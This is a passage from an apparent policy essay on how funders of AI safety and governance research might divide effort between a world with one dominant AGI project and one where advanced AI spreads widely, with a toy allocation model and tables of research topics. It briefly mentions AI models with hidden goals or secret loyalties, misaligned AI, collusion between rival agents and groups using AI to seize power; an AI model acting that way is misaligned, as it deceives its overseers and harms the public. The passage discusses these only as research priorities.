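Predd, Baker and colleagues (2026) describe a similar dependence at a larger scale in *Finding Common Ground in AGI Strategy Debates*, published by the research organisation RAND. They argue that the world needs conditions in which people can live alongside AI and keep meaningful control over their lives. They say it also needs security arrangements that keep competing powers stable enough to build those conditions. A programme for only one of these would be incomplete, because each depends on the other.

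### One Western project or several

Premise 4 is open to question because some researchers, besides studying AI, advise governments on how many AGI projects there should be. Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), a self-described rough research note, compares one central project with several competing ones.

Merging the projects would remove some of the pressure to race. However, regulation could also reduce that pressure, and competition sometimes leads companies to publish safety work or look for faults in each other's systems. The effect on the race with China is less clear. Pooling computing power might give the United States a bigger lead and so more time to pause. But China might respond by pooling its own, and American politicians might find it hard to pause a project they had created to beat China.

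It is also uncertain whether a single project would be more secure. It would have fewer separate systems to protect and more money to protect them, but it would be a more tempting target, and thieves might start trying earlier. It could also give them more ways in if it employed more people in more buildings than all the separate projects combined.

The clearest effect of merging the projects is that power becomes more concentrated. A single project would have no competitor with the skill to expose what it is doing. It would also have less reason to sell its best systems, so everybody else would have worse AI. Forethought thinks, with little confidence, that merging would do more harm than good for this reason. It also puts the risk from misaligned AI below 10%, lower than many others in the field do. Someone who thought that risk was 50% might accept more concentrated power for even a small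 improvement in safety.

The best argument in the literature for shared research comes from Forethought, which began by taking the difference between one project and several seriously. It concludes that this difference is smaller than the difference between a good and a bad version of either arrangement. It therefore recommends work that is useful in both cases, such as preventing secret loyalties and improving security.

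Some of its other proposals are meant to change the situation. For example, a government could require the leader to sell rivals the parameters of models trained with a tenth of the effective computing power used for its best model. If the leader's effective computing power grows tenfold each year, rivals would get the equivalent of a one-year-old model. If it grows threefold, they would get the equivalent of a model about two years old. Research on how to enforce this rule would help limit the leader's lead, whichever agenda it belonged to.

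Research on a plan can make the plan more likely to happen, even when the researchers oppose it. MIRI lists questions whose answers would make a US National Project somewhat safer, while insisting that nobody should start one. Having good answers ready could make the project easier to start.

### Keeping AI scarce or preparing for its spread

The same problem arises with the most dangerous capabilities. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) argues that governments should keep these capabilities from terrorists and small hostile states, as they do with materials for nuclear and chemical weapons. Under its proposal, governments would track advanced AI chips and stop smuggling, developers would protect their models' parameters, and AI companies would detect and refuse malicious requests, much as companies that make DNA to order check orders for known pathogens.

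The case for separate agendas is strongest where attacking is much easier than defending. An AI that helps someone design a virus could do irreversible damage before anybody had a vaccine. If only a few organisations hold such a system, governments can at least watch them while others prepare defences.

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue for resilience instead. Like Toner, they doubt that restrictions can keep working as costs fall. They also argue that restrictions leave fewer companies in control, so one failure can do more damage. Defences often work best far from the model. A model that writes a persuasive email has no way to detect whether its user will send it to customers or to victims of fraud, but an email provider can scan millions of messages for signs of fraud.

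The choice between restricting AI and building resilience probably depends on the danger. Software makers can repair a flaw within days, and the same AI that finds the flaw can help repair it, so resilience has a good chance of working for software. MIRI doubts that defence will keep up with biological weapons, which it thinks are much easier to make than to stop. It seems reasonable to restrict a few capabilities in biology and let most others spread while people strengthen their defences. That would require research on both restricted and widely distributed AI at the same time.

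Work on restrictions lengthens W if it succeeds, and may shorten H if it also keeps valuable AI from spreading. Hendrycks and colleagues want states to adopt AI widely in their economies and armed forces, so they don't want to keep it from everyone. They also expect states to threaten sabotage to deter one another from trying to seize superintelligence. MIRI points out that this deterrence requires AI projects to be secure enough to keep out terrorists but open enough for rival states to watch and disrupt. Very successful security research could therefore weaken the deterrence that the same strategy relies on.

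Publishing research can have the opposite effect. In *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017), Bostrom writes that openness about safety methods and goals is plausibly good in both the short and the long run. But openness about code, scientific results and perhaps capabilities could make the race just before advanced AI arrives so close that no team could win while using a safety method that slows it down. Researchers can often publish how to test a model without publishing how to build it, so sharing safety research doesn't have to spread the ability to build AI.

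Premise 4 holds for most topics, because researchers have far less influence than money, chips and governments. Twenty people who study how to detect hidden goals, for example, won't change how many companies can build AGI. The premise fails for research on security, chip controls, open release and the number of projects, because that work aims to change who has AI. If a funder bases its plans on a 60% chance of rapid spread and then pays for security research that reduces the chance to 30%, that research has made the plans out of date. Only topics like these need a judgement about which situation is better.

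### Which topics are shared

In the table, a topic counts as shared if a funder would want to fund it in both situations, even if it would be more valuable in one of them. The marks are judgements. The last column shows how success on the topic would probably affect who has AI.

| Research topic | Where it is useful | Reason | Effect on who has AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detecting hidden goals and secret loyalties | Shared | One leader needs it before a launch, and many buyers need it before they trust a model | Little |
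| Lowering the alignment tax | Shared, worth more with many actors | It persuades developers who would otherwise skip alignment | Little |
| How copies of one model behave in groups | Shared | A single company can run more than a thousand agents | Little |
| Emergency plans | Shared | Any developer may have to stop a system quickly | Little |
| Forecasting dangerous capabilities | Shared | Leaders need to know when to pause, and defenders when to start repairs | Little, unless forecasts hasten a race |
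| Protecting parameters from theft | Shared until developers publish the model | It preserves a leader's time for safety work and keeps dangerous systems from criminals | Lengthens W |
| Deciding how to spend a lead | Concentrated | A developer without a lead has no time to spend | Depends on how the leader uses it |
| Inspecting a few developers | Concentrated | Small groups can avoid inspectors, and there are too many pairs to check | May lengthen W |
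| Limits on who may instruct the strongest systems | Mainly concentrated | A small group is most dangerous when nobody else has comparable AI | Spreads control within a project |
| Bargaining and collusion between rivals' agents | Mainly distributed | The agents serve owners with conflicting interests | Little |
| Safeguards that survive changes to an open-weight model | Distributed | The developer no longer controls the copies | May encourage open release |
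| Repairing essential software with older AI | Mainly distributed | Thousands of owners need valuable AI and time to use it, though a leader could do some repairs for them | May raise the danger threshold |
| Preventing a slow loss of human influence | Mainly distributed | Companies and governments need years of valuable AI before they can do without people | May slow adoption |

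## How to divide research effort between the two situations

A funder who knows which topics are shared between the two situations still has to decide how much to spend on them. A researcher can't study how a leading company should use its lead and how hospitals can repair their software at the same time, and nobody can be sure which the world will need more. A small model with invented numbers illustrates what the decision depends on.

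### A model of the decision

Let p be the probability of the concentrated situation and 1 − p that of the distributed one. A funder puts a share x of all effort into research specific to the concentrated situation, y into research specific to the distributed situation and z into shared research, so that x + y + z = 1. The first people to study a problem tend to find the easiest results, so each kind of research has diminishing returns. In the model, doubling the benefit takes four times the effort. The expected benefit is

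p·a·√x + (1 − p)·b·√y + c·√z.

Here a, b and c measure how useful each kind of research is when it applies. The funder should keep moving effort to wherever a little more would help most, until it would help equally everywhere. That happens when

pa/√x = (1 − p)b/√y = c/√z,

so the best shares are proportional to (pa)², ((1 − p)b)² and c².

If p is 0.3, a is 2, and b and c are both 1, the three squares are 0.36, 0.49 and 1, which gives the split in the first row of the table. The other rows change one assumption at a time.

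| Assumptions | Specific to concentrated | Specific to distributed | Shared |
|---|---|---|---|
| p = 0.3 | 19% | 26% | 54% |
| p = 0.1 | 2% | 44% | 54% |
| p = 0.6 | 55% | 6% | 38% |
| p = 0.3, benefits grow with the logarithm of effort | 26% | 30% | 43% |
| p = 0.3, constant returns | 0% | 0% | 100% |

Shared research does well because it helps in both situations, so the model doesn't multiply its benefit by a probability. But its share depends heavily on c, and much of the dispute about separate agendas is in effect about the value of c. If shared research were half as useful, its share in the first row would fall from 54% to 23%.

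With constant returns, each extra researcher adds as much as the first, so the funder should put everything into the option with the largest of pa, (1 − p)b and c. If c were 0.65, the whole budget would go to the distributed situation at p = 0.3 and to the concentrated one at p = 0.35. Uncertainty is therefore a reason to divide effort only if returns diminish. Diminishing returns also keep the loss from misjudging p fairly small. A funder who plans for a p of 0.3 when the right figure is 0.6 still gets 91% of the best possible expected benefit.

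Starting an agenda also takes effort, such as hiring staff and learning the subject. Suppose that setting up either specific agenda takes 10% of all effort before it produces any results. At p = 0.3, both are still worth starting. At p = 0.1, the concentrated agenda would get only 2% of the effort even if starting it took no effort, so the funder should drop it. The concentrated agenda breaks even at about p = 0.22.

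The model assumes that only one kind of specific research will turn out to be useful. This fits 2026 badly, because 2026 partly resembles the mixed case, in which both kinds would be useful. The funder should then replace p and 1 − p with the probability that each kind is useful, and these can add up to more than 1. Suppose the concentrated situation has a probability of 10%, the mixed case 50% and the distributed case with quick spread 40%. Research on leading teams is then useful with a probability of 60% and research on widespread AI with a probability of 90%. The best shares are 44% for leading teams, 25% for widespread AI and 31% for shared research, whereas a funder who considered only the 10% would give research on leading teams almost nothing.

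### What advance knowledge is worth

In the first row of the table, the best split has an expected benefit of 1.36. If the funder knew that the concentrated situation was coming, it would put 80% of its effort into research specific to that situation and 20% into shared research, for a benefit of 2.24. If it knew that the distributed situation was coming, it would divide its effort equally between specific and shared research, for a benefit of 1.41. The average of these two benefits, weighted by the probability of each situation, is 1.66. Knowing in advance which situation was coming would therefore raise the expected benefit by 0.30, or more than a fifth.

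That is the most a forecast could be worth, and a funder who does nothing while waiting for it loses the work it could have done in the meantime. In the model, waiting is worthwhile only if it takes less than a third of the available research time (a little over three years out of ten).

The funder can do much better by working on shared research while it waits to learn which situation it is in. If it finds out halfway through, and has spent all its effort until then on shared research, the expected benefit is 1.63, nearly as high as if it had known from the start. In the distributed situation, it would have spent half its effort on shared research anyway.

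The weakness of this plan is that the model treats one year of work by fifty people as equal to five years by ten. Much research doesn't speed up in proportion to staff, because some experiments depend on the results of others and new staff need training. The useful information may also come too late. Researchers can learn the sign of H years before dangerous AGI, but they can't learn W that early.

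*The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work* models timing in more detail. It assumes a single funder who controls all the community's money for AI risk and chooses how much to spend each year on research and on influence. Real funders control only part of that money. If two funders each hold back because they expect the other to pay for the urgent work, it goes unfunded, and if both rush to fund the same work, they waste effort. Each funder therefore needs to know what the others are funding, as well as forecast how AI will develop.

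### What can be left to later AI

Another reason to wait is that AI may soon do much of the research. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) consider the view that people should work only on alignment now and let aligned superintelligence solve everything else, and they agree with it for some problems. For example, if AI is about to transform drug discovery, searching for drugs by hand today will add little that the AI wouldn't soon find. They also see limited value in preparing now for nanotechnology, which will probably come late.

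Other problems arise before AI is capable enough to solve them. A small group might use moderately capable AI to seize a country, and that group would then control the more capable AI that came later. AI also can't speed up some solutions much, because treaties need negotiation and political terms last for years. And some bargains are possible only before anyone knows who will win. The United States and China might each prefer a guaranteed 20% of the world's future power and resources to a 20% chance of all of it, but once one of them has superintelligence, it no longer has a reason to share.

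For the concentrated situation, this makes it urgent to set rules about who may instruct the strongest systems and to reach agreements on sharing their benefits, because both will be much harder once the likely winner is obvious. For the distributed situation, the urgent work includes safeguards for open-weight models, because a developer can't recall a model after publishing it. The electricity company's 400 days of repairs can't be put off either, unless AI shortens the slow parts, such as getting permission to switch off equipment. It makes more sense to delay searching code for flaws and running large numbers of similar experiments.

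Researchers can leave work to later AI only if they will have that AI and can trust it. In the concentrated situation, people outside the leading teams won't have it, so they will depend on those teams to do any work they postpone. They therefore have more reason to research that situation early, even if they think it is less likely.

MacAskill and Moorhouse warn against waiting for certainty, since by then it will be too late to prepare. They suggest agreeing in advance on a signal that rapid AI-driven progress has begun, such as AI doing half the work of machine learning researchers. A funder could use a similar signal to decide when to move money between agendas, provided the people and plans were already in place.

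### People or plans

In *AI Governance*, Dafoe (2020) argues for dividing effort without a formula. He describes three perspectives on advanced AI, each with a different focus.

| Perspective | Picture of advanced AI | Where attention should go |
|---|---|---|
| Superintelligence | One or a few AI agents vastly more capable than people | The groups most likely to build such an agent, and their culture, organisation and safety expertise |
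| AI ecology | Many kinds of agents, services and companies that exceed human abilities individually or together | A broad set of safety and governance problems, with more collaboration between fields |
| General-purpose technology | A technology like electricity that changes economies, armies and governments | Existing institutions, with help from social scientists and policy experts |

Of Dafoe's three perspectives, the superintelligence perspective best fits the concentrated situation, and the other two are closer to the distributed one. The match is imperfect because the perspectives concern what AI is like, while the two situations concern who has it.

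Dafoe thinks many analyses consider only *misuse* and *accidents*, where someone could have prevented the harm by being better motivated, more careful or more competent. He adds *structural risks*, for which it is hard to blame anyone in particular. The combustion engine contributed to urban sprawl, new forms of warfare and climate change, and no single engineer could have prevented these effects. AI might similarly make nuclear war more likely if better sensors revealed where a country hid its weapons. A funder who worries about such risks can't reduce them just by advising the company that builds the best model.

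Dafoe sees value in all three perspectives and is very unsure which dangers will matter most, so he wants a diverse research portfolio. He hopes the field will resemble a metropolis with close ties to computer science, social science and policymaking, rather than an isolated island. He admits that this makes it harder to set priorities, because someone who gives every subject a little weight, instead of ignoring most of them, has to decide how much each deserves.

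On what Dafoe calls the *product model*, research is valuable because it answers specific questions, as vaccine research is valuable because it produces a vaccine. He estimates that perhaps 80% of the value of AI governance research comes from other benefits. Research brings experts from other fields into the subject, makes researchers more competent and gives thoughtful people authority. It also widens the network of researchers, trains junior staff and helps them find jobs. A note in the Future of Humanity Institute copy of the essay gives a different estimate for AI safety research, with findings accounting for more of the value but still less than half.

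Dafoe's historical example is the failed attempt to put nuclear weapons under international control. H. G. Wells imagined atomic bombs in 1913, which helped the physicist Leo Szilard foresee the need for global control. But the outcome in 1945 and 1946 depended on details nobody could have known in 1913, including Soviet espionage, American public opinion and the personalities of a few officials. He concludes that any plan for international control of AI written many years ahead is almost certain to fail, though the people who try to write one will be better prepared when the time comes.

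If he is right, a wrong guess about the situation wastes less than it seems to. Imagine a project worth 10 in the situation it was designed for, with 2 coming from its findings and 8 from the people it trains and connects. If none of the value of the findings carries over to the other situation but half the value of the people does, the project is still worth 4 there. A funder should care less about the exact value of p and more about whether researchers could change subjects. An expert on inspecting data centres could probably help design audits for hospitals, but someone who studies secret loyalties in AI models might need years to become useful in treaty negotiations.

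That favours adaptable people, but it doesn't make agendas unnecessary. Dafoe thinks it may still be best to concentrate on producing good research, since people become experts by working on real questions. The 80% is one researcher's guess about a field that was very small in 2020, and he writes in his notes that the product model becomes more suitable as problems become clearer and more urgent, as several have since. A company that must decide this month whether to resume training needs a tested safety method, and a well-connected expert without one can give it only limited help. A sensible compromise would be to give each agenda a review date and hire some people who could move to the other one.

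### Plans that work in many futures

*Robust decision making* avoids relying on a single forecast. *Making Good Decisions Without Predictions* (Lempert, Popper and colleagues, 2013) describes how analysts at RAND use it. They start with the decision-makers' goals, options and uncertainties, and run a computer model under hundreds or thousands of sets of assumptions. They then look for the conditions in which a plan fails, and compare ways to fix it. The aim is to improve decisions without necessarily improving predictions (Lempert, 2025, *Supporting Climate-Related Decisions Under Uncertainty*).

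In one case, RAND tested a Californian water agency's 25-year plan in 200 possible futures. The plan failed in nearly 120 of them, meaning that it cost at least 20% more than expected. The main cause was a combination of less rain, less water reaching the ground's natural stores and unexpectedly large effects of climate change on imported water. RAND then kept the plan's first steps the same but had the agency check every five years whether supply was falling behind demand, and act if the gap grew too large. That change alone cut the number of failures to about 30. (RAND developed the method and chose the example, so its success here says little about how often the method helps.)

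A research funder could use the same approach and ask which values of p would change its decision, without needing an exact value. With the 10% starting cost from earlier, the concentrated agenda is worth keeping if p is above 22%. Two advisers who put p at 30% and 60% would both keep it, so they needn't settle their disagreement before starting. The funder could then check the gap between leading companies every few months and move staff if it passed a year. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) similarly recommends that American policy include measures to avoid disaster whatever course AGI takes and to keep as many options open as possible.

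*Tough enough?* (Mogensen and Thorstad, 2022) points out that the approach may still depend on hidden probabilities. Counting 30 failures among 200 futures seems to give every future equal weight. The allocation model has the same problem. A split of 29% for the concentrated situation, 20% for the distributed one and 51% for shared research looks robust because it achieves at least 80% of the best possible result in either situation. But a funder who believed p was 0.38 would choose the same split.

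Mogensen and Thorstad think this worry may have an answer. They also ask why anyone should settle for a plan that is good enough in many futures instead of looking for the best one. They suggest defending settling by comparing it to approval voting, in which voters mark every candidate they find acceptable and the candidate with the most marks wins. But someone still has to decide what counts as acceptable. In the allocation model, raising the standard slightly, to 85% of the best result in each situation, would rule out every split.

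### Where extra effort changes most

A less likely situation can deserve more effort if few people will work on it. In *Allocating risk mitigation across time*, Cotton-Barratt (2015) used this idea to compare research for human-level AI arriving within 20 years with research for it arriving in the 50 years after that. He argued that if nobody knows how hard a problem is, the chance of solving it grows roughly with the logarithm of the effort. An extra year of work then raises that chance about ten times as much for a problem that will get 100 years of work as for one that will get 1,000.

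Cotton-Barratt collected estimates from researchers at the Future of Humanity Institute. By their median estimates, early AI was only 0.22 times as likely as late AI, but today's research would be 1.5 times as relevant to early AI, and the problem of late AI would receive ten times as much work in total. Multiplying these gives 0.22 × 1.5 × 10 = 3.3, so by these estimates extra research on early AI was about three times as valuable as extra research on late AI.

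The same reasoning could apply to the concentrated situation. Suppose it has a 30% probability and will get 300 researcher-years of work, while the distributed situation has a 70% probability and will get 2,100, partly because banks and software companies pay to protect themselves. If the work is otherwise equally useful, an extra researcher-year is three times as valuable for the concentrated situation. Research on groups that nobody pays to protect, such as small hospitals, might deserve priority for the same reason.

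Cotton-Barratt's answer reverses if research attracts more research. In his second model, work on each problem grows exponentially, so an early contribution to late AI has decades to attract further work. The ratio of the value of early-AI research to that of late-AI research falls to 0.22 × 3 = 0.66, where 3 is the estimated ratio of past work on late AI to past work on early AI. Research on late AI is then about one and a half times as valuable. In the first model, the value ratio is 0.12 with the lowest estimate for every factor and 153 with the highest. Because the result can change that much, the model is better for finding neglected topics than for setting a budget.

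He concluded that uncertainty about whether AI will arrive early or late might call for "a portfolio of separate efforts" instead of one strategy for both cases. This somewhat supports separate agendas, but early and late AI differ in how much time researchers have, while the concentrated and distributed situations might have the same deadline. If they do, only differences in interest and funding would make one of them more neglected.

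### Specialists in a diverse field

Even if the field should divide its effort between the two situations, individual researchers can specialise. Suppose 100 researchers have ten years each, and learning any of the three kinds of work takes two years. If everyone does all three, each spends six years learning and four doing research, which gives 400 researcher-years of research. If everyone specialises in one, each has eight years for research, and the total is 800. The field can get the split in the first row of the table by having about 19 people work full-time on the concentrated situation, instead of having all 100 spend 19% of their time on it.

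Nobody assigns researchers to topics. They follow salaries, colleagues and the news, so too many may choose the same specialism. Another problem, noticed by Cotton-Barratt, is that people don't want to spend twenty years preparing for an unlikely scenario when the work will probably look pointless afterwards. If the concentrated situation has a probability of 0.3, a researcher who prepares for it has a 70% chance of this happening. Funders could counter this by offering long contracts and judging the work on its quality instead of on whether the situation arose. They could also publish how many people work on each topic, so newcomers could see which ones were short of staff.

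Specialists may also become poor judges of p, since somebody who has spent ten years preparing for one situation has a reason to think it likely. Funders should ask for their advice on what the research needs, but let people whose jobs don't depend on the outcome divide the budget.
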